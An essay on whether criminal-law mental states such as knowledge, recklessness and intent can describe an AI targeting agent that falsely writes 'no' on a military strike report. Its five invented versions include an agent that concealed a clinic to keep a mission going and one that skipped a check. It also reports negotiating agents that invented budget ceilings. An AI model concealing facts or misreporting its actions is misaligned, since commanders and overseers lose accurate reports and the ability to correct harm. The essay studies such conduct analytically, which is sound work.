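# Honest error, willful blindness and concealment: can criminal law's mental states describe an AI agent that mislabels its own action?

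## One false strike report and the states of mind that could lie behind it

Most serious crimes require both a prohibited act and an accompanying state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element, or mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"). A clerk who files a false official report may have copied a wrong figure from a bad source, guessed, deliberately avoided checking, or lied. The report can be identical in all of these cases, but criminal law treats them very differently. Software built on language models can now search databases, recommend actions and fill in records with little human direction, so it can also produce false reports, including reports on military strikes. It is an open question whether the law's categories describe anything real in such software.

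### Five versions of the same "no"

In this invented case, an AI agent works for a military targeting cell. It helps select a building, an officer approves the choice, and an aircraft destroys the building, which was a clinic. The agent then completes the strike report and writes "no" for the entry "possible law-of-war violation: yes/no".

Here are five accounts of how the "no" came about.

(A) The agent received an outdated site list. It showed the building as a storage depot, and nothing else the agent read contradicted this.

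(B) The agent knew the building was a clinic. It had noted one armed guard at the door and wrongly thought the guard's presence removed the clinic's legal protection.

(C) The agent put the chance of a clinic at 20 per cent and did not say so anywhere in the report.

(D) The agent thought there was very likely a clinic at the strike site. A quick database query would have settled the question, but the agent skipped it because confirming the clinic would have halted the mission.

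(E) The agent knew that the building was a clinic, knew that the entry should be "yes", and hid the fact.

An officer who reads the report sees the same two letters every time, so any difference has to come from somewhere else. Explaining where requires some basic terms. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. The model writes a step, a surrounding program carries it out (by querying a database or editing a file, say), and the result returns to the model as new text, repeating until the task ends. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for legal practitioners, describes agentic AI as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multi‑step actions". Many models write out reasoning before they act or answer, and this text is called the chain of thought.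 Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes each piece of text and uses to produce its next word.

An investigator has more to go on than the report. The log of the agent's queries would show the stale list in version A. The 20 per cent estimate in version C might be written out in the chain of thought, or it might exist only as a pattern in the activations. The model might also never have formed a single estimate, in which case version C would be an explanation that others constructed afterwards. For now, "knew" and "thought" can mean what they would mean for a human staff officer filling in the same form. Whether a language model can have anything that deserves those words is a separate problem.

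Version A has a recent human parallel. On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Dangers of Hegseth’s “Warfighter” Ethos*, a critical commentary, puts the dead at more than 168 civilians and cites New York Times reporting that outdated intelligence had misidentified the building. Defense officials speaking anonymously in RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* said the US government had intelligence that the site had been converted into a school, but it never reached the people who planned the strike. If that account is right, the planners made an honest mistake while others in the government had the correct information. An agent working from a stale list would be in the planners' position, and finding that it made an honest error would not settle who should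 have updated the list.

### Four levels of culpability

The usual classification of guilty states of mind in American law comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The Code has no legal force on its own, but Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea*, count thirty-four US states that have adopted it or drawn heavily on it.

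Section 2.02 of the Code defines four levels and applies them separately to each element of an offence. An element can be the nature of the conduct, a surrounding circumstance, or a result. In the example, writing "no" is conduct, the fact that the building was a clinic is a circumstance, and the patients' deaths are a result.

Purpose is the highest level. A person acts purposely toward a result when it is his "conscious object" to cause it. He acts purposely toward a circumstance when he is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists.

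A person acts knowingly when he is aware that the circumstance exists, or that his conduct is practically certain to cause the result, even if he does not want that result.

A person is reckless when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation, given the purpose of his conduct and what he knew.

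Negligence is the lowest of these mental states. The person is unaware of a risk of that kind but should have noticed it, and failing to notice it is a gross departure from reasonable care.

There is no culpability below negligence. Proof of a higher level also satisfies a requirement for any lower one. If a statute prescribes no level for an element, recklessness is enough under section 2.02(3).

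The table classifies the five versions, assuming that the agent's beliefs did not change between the strike and the report. Version B shows why the two columns must concern different propositions.

| Version | At the strike: "this building is a clinic" | At the report: "this 'no' is false" |
|---|---|---|
| A, stale list | Off the ladder, or negligence if the agent should have noticed the list's age | The same |
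| B, armed guard | Knowledge | Off the ladder, or negligence if the legal error was a gross one |
| C, 20 per cent | Recklessness, if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable | Recklessness, with an argument for knowledge |
| D, skipped query | Knowledge, by way of the high-probability rule | Knowledge, by the same rule |
| E, hidden clinic | Knowledge | Knowledge, and purpose as to misleading the reader |

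In version A the agent has a false belief about a fact. Under section 2.04, such a mistake is a defence when it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. The agent's mistake rules out knowledge, but it does not rule out negligence if the list was dated three years earlier and the agent had access to a newer one.

Version B differs most between the columns. At the time of the strike, the agent had every relevant fact right but was wrong about the law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, expressly allows sentries to guard a medical unit without the unit losing its protection. Section 2.02(9) makes ignorance of the law irrelevant to most offences, so the agent's mental state for the strike is knowledge. But the entry in the report is itself a legal label, and an agent that believes the label is right does not know that it is false.

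Version C depends on whether the risk was "substantial" and "unjustifiable". The Code sets no percentage for "substantial", and whether a risk is unjustifiable depends on what the actor hoped to gain by taking it. A 20 per cent chance of mislabelling a parked truck is easier to justify than the same chance of having bombed a clinic, which looks very hard to justify when the agent could have mentioned it in a line of text. Section 2.01(3) attaches liability to a pure omission only where the law imposes a duty to act. Liability for leaving out the 20 per cent would therefore require such a duty, but liability for writing "no" would not, because writing it is an act.

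Under section 2.02(7) of the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. In version D, the agent thought a clinic highly likely and held no contrary belief, so it counts as knowing. The skipped query does not matter under this rule, although it is central to the separate doctrine of willful blindness that American courts apply.

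Version E counts as knowledge on any view. It also counts as purpose if the agent's conscious object was to mislead the reader, as it usually is when someone hides something. The agent's reason for hiding, perhaps to keep the mission going or to protect the unit, is its motive, which the Code's four levels do not include.

### Two acts, two moments

The law assesses the state of mind at the time of each act. The agent helped to choose the target and later filled in the form, and its state of mind could have been culpable during either act but not the other.

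Suppose version A is true at the moment of the strike. An hour later, drone footage shows hospital beds in the rubble. The agent processes the footage and then writes "no". It made an honest mistake about the target and then gave a knowingly false report, but what it learned after the strike does not make the strike a knowing one. A human investigator would easily separate the mistake from the false report if the log records when the footage arrived.

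The opposite case can arise because an agent's working memory is largely the text that the surrounding program gives it. If the strike takes place in one session and a fresh session writes the report from a summary that omits the clinic, only the system that chose the target had that information. Both systems may run the same model under the same name. A human officer can forget too, but rarely so completely or within minutes. Anyone who asks what "the agent" knew therefore has to specify both the moment and the text that was in front of the model at that moment.

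### War-crimes law and the word "wilful"

The Model Penal Code concerns ordinary American crimes. A strike on a clinic also raises the law of war crimes, which by default requires a more culpable mental state. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a conviction requires that the person committed the material elements of the crime "with intent and knowledge", unless another provision sets a different standard. The United States is not a party to the treaty. A person intends conduct when he means to engage in it. He intends a consequence when he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge is awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

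This default includes neither recklessness nor negligence. An American statute modeled on the Code requires recklessness when it prescribes no mental state, whereas a Rome Statute crime that prescribes none requires intent and knowledge. Judges of the Court at first disagreed about Article 30. In 2007, a pre-trial chamber in the case against Thomas Lubanga read it to include a person who foresees a consequence as possible and reconciles himself to it. Another pre-trial chamber rejected that reading in the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2009, and in 2014 the Appeals Chamber in Lubanga's case described the standard for foreseen consequences as virtual certainty.

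If that is the law, version C falls outside the default for the strike. Version D is harder to place because Article 30 has no counterpart to the Code's high-probability rule. A court would have to decide whether a suspect who strongly suspected the truth but chose not to check had "awareness" of it.

Older treaties use "wilful" instead. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 list "wilful killing" among their grave breaches, and Additional Protocol I applies "wilfully" to several kinds of unlawful attack. In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross took "wilfully" to include recklessness, meaning accepting a possible result without being certain of it, but not ordinary negligence. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this reading in 2003, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo.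 The practical argument for this reading is that commanders seldom know for certain what is inside a building, so a rule that required certainty would excuse those who fire without caring what is there.

The argument against it rests on the text of the Rome Statute, which makes "intentionally" attacking hospitals a crime, and on the principle that courts should read criminal prohibitions narrowly. American military practice tends to support this view. After a US aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, General Joseph Votel presented the findings of the military investigation and said that the label of war crime is typically reserved for intentional acts.

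Domestic American law adds two more meanings of "wilful". Under section 2.02(8) of the Code, acting knowingly normally satisfies a requirement of wilfulness. In some regulatory fields, according to Just Security, prosecutors must also show that the accused knew the act was unlawful. On the Red Cross reading, the strike in version C counts as wilful. On the Code's reading, C no longer counts but B still does, because the agent in B knew that the building was a clinic. On the regulatory reading, B doesn't count either, because the agent thought the strike was lawful. A rule that forbids an agent to make "wilful" misstatements would need to specify which meaning it uses.

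### What has to be reported

None of this settles whether the right entry was "yes". For US forces, that depends on Directive 2311.01, which governs the Department of Defense's law of war program. VanLandingham (2022), in *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, traces the directive to 1974 and to atrocities by American service members in Vietnam, including at My Lai, which the Army had at first falsely recorded as a combat success.

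The current edition of the directive dates from 2 July 2020, according to *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*, a list that the Department of Defense's lawyers maintain. The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, was still relying on that edition in June 2026. Its memorandum of that month, *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026), requires public casualty figures to rest on credible information consistent with the directive.

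The 2020 text defines a reportable incident as one that a unit commander or other responsible official determines, based on credible information, potentially involves a war crime or other violation of the law of war. The definition also covers conduct in military operations that would be a war crime if it occurred during an armed conflict. The official only has to conclude that the information merits further review, not that a violation occurred. Military personnel, civilian employees and contractors who accompany the force must report such incidents up the chain of command.

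The earlier edition's wording, which the Department of Defense Inspector General quoted in a report on two US commands, was a "possible, suspected, or alleged violation" for which there is credible information. Both versions set a low bar, and the newer one gives the determination to an identifiable official. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that US Africa Command's policy still used outdated definitions of a reportable incident. An agent that followed such a policy could make an honest legal error because its instructions were out of date.

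The trigger has no mental element, so the duty is the same whether the pilot was careless, the pilot was misled, or no one was at fault. Applying this to the example gives results that do not match who is to blame.

In version A, nobody in the targeting cell has any information that points to a clinic, and a careful human would also have written "no". The duty arises when someone learns otherwise. In version B, the agent had the facts that call for review, a clinic and one guard, and the directive leaves the judgment on those facts to a commander or other official. The agent decided the legal point itself and wrote "no", which kept the question from the person who was supposed to answer it. Versions D and E clearly call for "yes".

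Version C is the difficult one because "credible" has no percentage attached. The glossary of the 2026 memorandum, written for public statements about casualties, gives some idea of how the department judges credibility. The department considers how reliable the source is, how the source obtained the information, and whether other information supports or contradicts it. By that approach, a 20 per cent estimate probably merits review if it rests on one good witness who saw patients going in, but it may not if it reflects only how common clinics are in the district.

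The word "possible" in the entry is ambiguous. The agent in version C did not know that the building was a clinic, but by its own estimate it knew that a violation was possible, and the entry is about possible violations. Read literally, its "no" was a knowing falsehood, which would move version C up from recklessness to knowledge. I doubt that this reading is right. Every strike carries some chance of error, and if any chance above zero required a "yes", every report would have one and the entry would be useless. It makes more sense to read "possible" in line with the directive, as "credible information merits review". Version C is then a case of recklessness again, provided the agent was aware of a substantial risk that its information met that standard. The designer of a form can avoid the ambiguity by asking for the estimate and its basis instead of a yes or no. Leaving out the 20 per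 cent would then be a plain misstatement.

The duty to report binds people. An AI agent is not a soldier, employee or contractor, so it breaches no duty when it falsely answers "no". But its false answer may mean the commander never sees the information the whole procedure depends on.

### Whether people can tell the levels apart

The five versions were easy to place because each stated the state of mind, but ordinary people have trouble telling mental states apart even when they are written out. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) reports the first large set of experiments on whether lay people divide mental states as the Model Penal Code assumes. Earlier studies were small and contradictory. A 1992 study at the University of Washington found that students could separate only the two extremes, intent and negligence, while Paul Robinson and John Darley found in the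 early 1990s that people assign punishment much as the Code does. But in both studies each subject read every variation of the same story, which makes the difference being tested easy to notice.

Shen and colleagues wrote thirty three-sentence stories about a man called John who causes harm, ranging from trivial damage to death. Each story had five versions, one for each of the Code's levels and one in which John was blameless, making 150 scenarios. Only the middle sentence differed between versions. In one story John drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash; in the reckless version he leaves the planks there although he is aware of a substantial risk that someone will be hurt. As a check, nine criminal law professors read all 150 scenarios and identified the intended mental state 84 per cent of the time. The experiments used 1,326 American adults recruited online, and each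 participant in the main tasks saw every story once, in one of its five versions.

In the sorting task, 201 people had the legal definitions at hand and picked the one they thought fitted John's state of mind. They correctly identified blameless conduct 88 per cent of the time, purposeful conduct 78 per cent, knowing conduct 50 per cent, negligent conduct 48 per cent and reckless conduct 40 per cent. Guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time.

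Other groups rated how much John deserved to be punished, from 0 to 9. On average they ranked purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct in the Code's order, but they mostly did not distinguish knowing from reckless conduct. Among people who had seen no definitions, the ratings for those two differed significantly in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those six the reckless John was rated as deserving more punishment. Neither practice nor definitions, whether shown once or kept on the screen throughout, helped. Even participants who sorted at least three quarters of the scenarios correctly did not punish the two significantly differently.

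Shen and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the other boundaries are differences of kind. John either wanted the harm or didn't, and he was either aware of the risk or unaware of it. Recklessness and knowledge differ only in the degree of awareness, and the Code does not fix where "practically certain" begins. Some of the confusion may also come from the scenarios, which signaled recklessness with phrases such as "very likely" that a reader could fairly take to mean something near knowledge.

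Ginther and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, tested that possibility on more than 1,600 new participants. Small changes of wording made recklessness significantly easier to recognise, but knowledge and recklessness remained by far the hardest states to classify, and better sorting did not lead people to punish the two differently. People seem both to confuse the categories and, when they do see the difference, to think it matters little, at least for harmful results. Ginther and colleagues also describe a 2012 study by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley about an employer whose workman is electrocuted during a repair. The stated risk of injury varied from 3 to 100 per cent. At 3 per cent, in the version where the employer was reckless, 35 per cent of participants still said he had acted intentionally.

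For the strike report, the least reliable distinction is between version C and versions D and E. In some offences, that distinction determines whether there is a crime at all. Shen and colleagues list false reporting among the offences for which the Code requires knowledge and recklessness is not enough. These results suggest that lay reviewers classifying agent transcripts would identify honest mistakes fairly well but often disagree about whether an agent "knew" or "took a chance".

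There is reason to expect people to do somewhat better with the strike report. The 2011 experiments tested only results, such as injured cyclists, whereas the fact that a building was a clinic is a circumstance. Shen and colleagues regard knowledge of an existing fact as more straightforward than knowledge of a future risk, and they proposed testing circumstances next. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), a later article from the same research group, studied how potential jurors attribute mental states within legal frameworks and noted how little empirical work existed. The law professors' 84 per cent suggests that training may also help.

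In real trials, as Shen and colleagues point out, no witness testifies that the defendant was consciously aware of a substantial risk, so jurors have to infer it from what he did. An agent's chain of thought, however, sometimes includes such a statement. The agent might write that there is a good chance the building is a clinic and that it will proceed anyway, which is almost word for word how the experimenters signalled recklessness. Yet participants in the sorting task, who had sentences like that and the definitions in front of them, identified recklessness correctly only two times in five.

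## Whether an AI agent can know, suspect or intend anything

Reviewers can sort the five versions of the strike report only if the agent has mental states of some kind. Several legal scholars doubt that it does. They argue that the law's terms of culpability, such as "knowingly" and "recklessly", apply only to someone with beliefs and intentions, and that current AI systems have neither in the relevant sense. If the scholars are right, the agent could not have made even the honest mistake in version A, because an honest mistake is a false belief.

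### The two premises

The Model Penal Code's wording supports the first premise. Its definitions of purpose, knowledge and recklessness refer to what a person is conscious or aware of. Negligence requires no awareness, but the law still compares the person with a reasonable human in the same situation.

The second premise rests on how language models work. A model trained to continue text will write "the building is a clinic" when that sentence is likely to come next. A critic can therefore explain the sentence without supposing that anything in the model believes it. Nor has anyone shown that current systems are conscious.

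Both premises are plausible, but the argument works only if "belief" means the same thing in each. If it means what a human staff officer has, including awareness, the second premise is probably true, but the first is debatable, because courts have never been able to examine anyone's awareness directly and so they infer it from conduct. If a belief is instead any state that stores information and guides action, the first premise is easier to accept, and the second becomes an empirical question about each system.

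In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin claim only a limited version of the second premise, that current AI agents do not have intentions "in the way that humans do". They worry that people who use AI might escape liability that depends on intent, because the program that did the harm intended nothing. In American libel law, for example, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. No one can prove such knowledge or recklessness in a language model that invents a scandal.

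Ayres and Balkin would solve this with objective standards, which apply to conduct regardless of anyone's actual state of mind. The law could require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions. These duties would fall on the people and companies that design, deploy and use the system, much as they do when a defective product passes through many hands before injuring someone. They argue that intent requirements protect human freedom, which a program does not have.

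Under an objective standard, the main question about the strike report would be whether the targeting cell supplied a current site list, forced a database query before each strike, and had a human check the "no" entries. A unit that let the agent run on a three-year-old list would fail the standard even if the agent concealed nothing.

The remedy is weaker in war than in the civilian cases that Ayres and Balkin discuss. It works mainly by making people pay for harm, but the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets private parties sue the US government for negligence, excludes claims arising from combatant activities in time of war. Criminal law is not an easy substitute, since the Rome Statute by default requires intent and knowledge. An objective standard also treats versions A and E alike if the unit took the same precautions in both, although an engineer would need to repair very different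 things in each.

### Intent as a tool of the law

*The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 draft article by Gervais and Nay, argues that people who deny that machines can have intentions misunderstand legal intent, and it cites Ayres and Balkin's essay as an example. On Gervais and Nay's account, legal intent is a device for allocating responsibility, and the law has long applied it without looking into minds. In 1954 a Virginia court held a man to a written sale of his farm, although he said he had signed as a joke, because his conduct reasonably conveyed agreement. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds. American statutes also recognise contracts that "electronic agents" form when no human is watching.

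Gervais and Nay also use this to answer the philosopher John Searle, who held that any meaning in a computer's states comes from its human designers. They reply that the law has never required an entity's intentions to originate with it, and that a corporation's intentions also come from others.

Legal analysis of an AI system can separate three layers. Status concerns whether the system is a legal person with rights. Attribution concerns whether the law treats its conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. Governance covers liability rules, regulation and insurance. The law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without recognizing the system as a legal person.

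Gervais and Nay therefore disagree with Ayres and Balkin less than they seem to. Both pairs reject legal personhood as the solution, allow the law to ascribe intentions, and place responsibility on humans. In criminal law, Gervais and Nay even refuse to attribute intent to the machine itself, because punishment requires a target that people can meaningfully blame.

They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: its autonomy, its persistence toward a goal, how far its design invites reliance, how opaque it is, and the setting in which people deploy it. These may be sensible grounds for holding a company responsible, but they do little to distinguish the five versions of the strike report. The agent's opacity, the officer's reliance on it, and the setting are the same in all five. Only autonomy and persistence could differ between an agent that made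 a mistake and one that hid the truth, and even those could be the same in both.

Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments on persistence and initiative. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system in a test environment with missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. Over fifty trials the agent changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never substituted a different goal. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence in a hundred sessions. They always reached agreement, and they used tactics their instructions did not mention, including made-up budget ceilings.

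An invented budget ceiling is the closest thing in these experiments to the false "no", because it is a false statement that serves a goal. It is still weak evidence of an intention to deceive. Bluffing about budgets is common in human bargaining, so a model could reproduce the bluff from its training text without representing the other side's beliefs. Another concern is that Claude Code, an AI programming tool, built and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering.

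### Intent as a cause of behaviour

The word "functional" has two meanings in this debate. Gervais and Nay use it to mean the purpose intent serves in law. Other writers use it to mean the role intent plays inside the agent, and they count a state as knowledge or intent if it plays that role in producing action. Only the second approach could distinguish version A from version E, because the law's purposes are the same in both but the "no" has different causes.

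Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, based his definition of intent on criminal law, partly because he thought a definition founded on precedent would protect programmers better than one from psychology or ethics. Under his definition, an agent directly intends a result only if it had other actions available, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action could cause the result, and aims at the result. To test for an aim, an investigator can ask whether the agent would do something else if the action could no longer bring about the result.

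A person can intend a result without it being likely. An assassin who takes a very long shot and hits still intended to hit. Ashton also quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head to see his intent. He points out that investigators can inspect an algorithm, although some algorithms never predict the results of their actions, so there may be no forecast to find.

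*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a more formal definition, in which an agent intends an outcome if it would lose its reason for acting once the outcome was guaranteed anyway. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow without it.

The full definition needs a few terms. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. A setting is one complete way the background facts might be. Utility is a number for how good things are by the agent's own standards, and expected utility is its average over the settings, weighted by their probability in the agent's own model of the world. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes outcomes O in setting e when all of these hold:

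1. O belongs to some set of outcomes Y. Each outcome in Y has its own set of settings, and e is in the sets for the outcomes in O.
2. The agent could have followed another policy, π′, such that EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y held fixed). The right-hand side is the expected utility of π′ if the outcomes in Y, in their settings, came out just as they would have under π.
3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings satisfies condition 2.

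In version E the agent knows the building was a clinic, so its model has one relevant setting. Suppose it cares only about keeping the mission going. If it writes "no", the commander stays unaware and the mission continues, for a utility of 10. If it writes "yes", the commander learns of the clinic and halts the mission, for a utility of 0.

If we hold fixed that the commander stays unaware whatever the entry says, writing "yes" also yields 10. Since 10 ≤ 10, condition 2 holds. Condition 3 holds too, because with nothing held fixed the inequality becomes 10 ≤ 0, which is false. The agent therefore intended to keep the commander unaware. The same calculation shows that it intended the mission to continue, so the definition counts both the end and the means as intended.

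Suppose the "no" also delays compensation for the patients' families. Even if that delay were guaranteed whichever answer the agent gave, "yes" would be no more attractive, because it would still stop the mission. So the agent did not intend the delay, even if it foresaw it.

The definition gives a different result for Version B, although both agents had the same facts about the building and wrote the same word. The agent in Version B wrongly thinks that the armed guard ended the clinic's protection, and it wants to enter the correct label. If the commander were certain to stay unaware, the agent would still think "yes" was the wrong label and would have no more reason to write it than before. Keeping the commander unaware was therefore not part of its reason for writing "no".

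Ward and colleagues' definition of intention does not cover knowledge. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car in their sense, but under the Code he destroys it knowingly. A functional account of knowledge has to look at how the agent uses information. If an agent knows that a building is a clinic, its information should come from evidence. It should also say so when asked directly, unless it has a reason to hide the answer, and use the fact in other tasks, such as planning a route for ambulances. If it only suspects that the building is a clinic, its behavior should vary with the strength of the suspicion, for example by running more checks as the probability rises.

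A sceptic can object that a thermostat also has a state that tracks a fact and guides an action, yet no one holds it criminally responsible. Ward and colleagues partly accept this. A very broad range of systems can count as having intent under the behavioural form of their definition, which fits better the more a system resembles a rational agent that adapts to any change in its environment. A thermostat adapts to one variable, while an agent that uses the fact about the clinic in a route plan, a casualty estimate and a conversation is much closer to the human case. The functional reply therefore makes knowledge partly a matter of degree, which is awkward for courts, which must convict or acquit.

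### Testing for intent without opening the model

In practice, no one can directly observe a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. It tests whether the agent changes what it does when an outcome in the environment is fixed. They prove that the two definitions agree when the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policies only if the new one is strictly better. Language models meet those conditions approximately at best, and it is unclear how closely.

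A demonstration of the test used GPT-4, OpenAI's language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the message included the fact that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. On the behavioural definition, this is evidence that the model gave its first answer in order to get the user medical attention.

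In another demonstration, a system prompt (a standing instruction that the operator gives the model) set the goal of getting the user to say "banana" once. The model hinted at yellow fruit. It stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana, but carried on if the user mentioned an apple. These single demonstrations show only how the test works and don't measure a success rate.

An investigator could rerun the strike report case and tell the agent that no one will read the entry. If the agent then writes "yes", its original "no" probably served to influence a reader. If it writes "no" again, version E becomes less likely, though the agent may not have believed that the entry would go unread.

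### Role-play, shifting answers and divided knowledge

In the banana demonstration, one line of text gave the model its goal, and another line could have replaced it. So when a model plays a ruthless staff officer who hides clinics, it is unclear whether the model has a guilty intention or has only written one for a character.

An investigator can ask what the agent takes to be real. A human actor who signs a false report on stage deceives no one, because he and the audience know that the report is a prop. If the agent writes a false report only because it treats the scene as fiction or a training exercise, it has mistaken a real report for a pretend one. This is a mistake of fact, which places the agent nearer to version A than to version E. If the agent has evidence that the report is real and still keeps adjusting the record so that the commander does not find out, the role is controlling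 real actions, and the character's intention explains the false record. That intention belongs to the model together with its prompt, so an investigator should not assume that the same model would have it under another prompt.

The functional reply has more trouble with shifting answers. Suppose the agent says the building was a clinic when asked about medical sites, but agrees it was a depot when asked to confirm that. Humans are suggestible too, but if trivial changes of wording regularly reverse the answer, the agent has no stable state that functions as a belief. The right finding may be that it neither knew what the building was nor was mistaken about it, in which case none of the five versions would be true of the agent.

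Ward and colleagues found a case in which intent is difficult to judge. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the behavioural test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because its behaviour changed once that outcome was guaranteed.

There are at least two better explanations. The model may not have identified the text as bomb-making instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case the extra sentence changed its belief. Or it may have recognised the text from the start but given more weight to avoiding harm once it read "C-4", in which case the sentence changed its goal. The behaviour is the same either way. Telling the strike agent that no one will read its entry could also change more than one thing, so the behavioural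 tests of role-play and shifting beliefs need carefully matched prompts.

Knowledge can also be divided between agents. A main agent often starts a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the task and sends back a summary. For example, the subagent might read a file that identifies the clinic but leave this out of its summary, and the main agent might then write "no". At least one disputed incident in 2026 involved a subagent.

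American corporate law has a doctrine under which this would count as knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The bank had to report withdrawals of more than $10,000, and a customer had repeatedly taken out more than that in a single visit by using several cheques that were each below the limit. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the total of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and another knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that corporations divide knowledge into compartments and should not benefit from doing so.

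Courts and scholars dispute how far collective knowledge extends. Critics object that adding up innocent fragments of knowledge produces a guilty mind that no one had. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected collective knowledge as a way to prove the required mental state in a civil fraud case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation. The Bank of New England decision did not rest on collective knowledge alone, because the offence also required wilfulness, and the court relied on evidence of how the bank and its staff had treated the reporting duty.

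The answer is clearer under the functional account than under the doctrine. If the fact never reached the process that wrote "no", it played no part in that answer. The system stored the fact without using it, so saying "the agent knew" would hide the actual fault, which is that information was lost. The answer changes if the main agent told the subagent to leave out anything that might halt the mission, because the main agent then arranged its own ignorance, much as in version D. If the subagent dropped the fact to keep the mission going, the subagent fits version E and the main agent fits version A.

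The bank's conviction may be a better guide to judging the humans than the agent. When a unit splits a task so that no part of the system ever has all the relevant information, it has chosen that arrangement, as a bank chooses how to organise its tellers.

### Whether people attribute knowledge to robots

Philosophers commonly think it absurd to blame a robot. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether other people agree. They recruited 614 people in the United States online and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too fast.

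Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". The story said whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and it ended either with a dry season and serious illness or with heavy rain and no harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, whether he knew he would pollute the water, and whether he wanted to.

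Jarvis's knowledge affected judgments of blame and wrongness far more than the type of agent Jarvis was. Partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, gives the share of variation that a factor accounts for after setting aside the variation due to other factors. For blame, it was about 22 per cent for knowledge and 4 per cent for the type of agent. For wrongness, it was about 19 per cent for knowledge, and the type of agent had no significant effect. The type of agent also had no significant overall effect on how much knowledge or desire people attributed to Jarvis.

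Stuart and Kneer then tested whether participants meant "knew" figuratively. They offered these wordings on one screen: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware. If participants had meant "knew" figuratively, they should have preferred the weaker wordings for the robot, but they showed no significant tendency to do so.

Only the robot received less blame when the pollution made people ill than when rain prevented the harm, the reverse of the usual pattern for humans. When the robot knew of the risk and harm followed, participants also rated its knowledge lower than a human's. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm leads people to look for a human to hold responsible, but they did not test that explanation.

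In two of the four robot versions, the story stated that the robot knew, so the knowledge ratings for those versions partly reflect what participants had read. Participants could have rejected that description but mostly accepted it. However, the experiment cannot show that they would infer knowledge from a robot's conduct alone, and a strike report has no narrator to state what the agent knew. In earlier work that Stuart and Kneer review, people judged a decision about a missile strike equally wrong whether a human, an AI controlling a drone, or an autonomous drone made it, so the tendency extends to military cases.

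These findings are about how people use words, so they cannot establish that a machine has these mental states. They do weaken the claim that the ordinary meaning of "know" plainly excludes machines. They also suggest that reviewers will readily write "the agent knew" in an investigation, with or without evidence. That can shift attention away from the humans involved. Stuart and Kneer cite research in which the more people blamed an AI system, the less they blamed its owners and designers.

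### Punishment, human responsibility and diagnosis

How much the sceptical argument matters depends on whether someone wants to use the mental-state categories to punish a machine, decide which humans are responsible, or find out what went wrong.

Punishment depends most on the machine having a mind. In their analysis of AI systems under criminal law, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor ask separately whether a system can perform the criminal act, whether it can have the required mental state, and whether it has the cognitive capacities needed for responsibility. A functional account helps mainly with the second question. An agent could intend, in Ward and colleagues' sense, to mislead a commander without understanding why that is wrong.

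Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, show that a coherent case for punishment is possible even if an AI has no mental states of its own. The law could impute a human's mental state to the machine, as it does with corporations, or require none, as it does in strict-liability offences. Punishment might also deter developers and express condemnation. But they conclude that it is unjustified, because it would require radical legal change and might have serious drawbacks, and that modest changes to the law governing people would work better. If the sceptics are right, only these fictional routes to punishment remain. Gervais and Nay add that penalties have little practical force against an AI agent because it can reappear as another copy.

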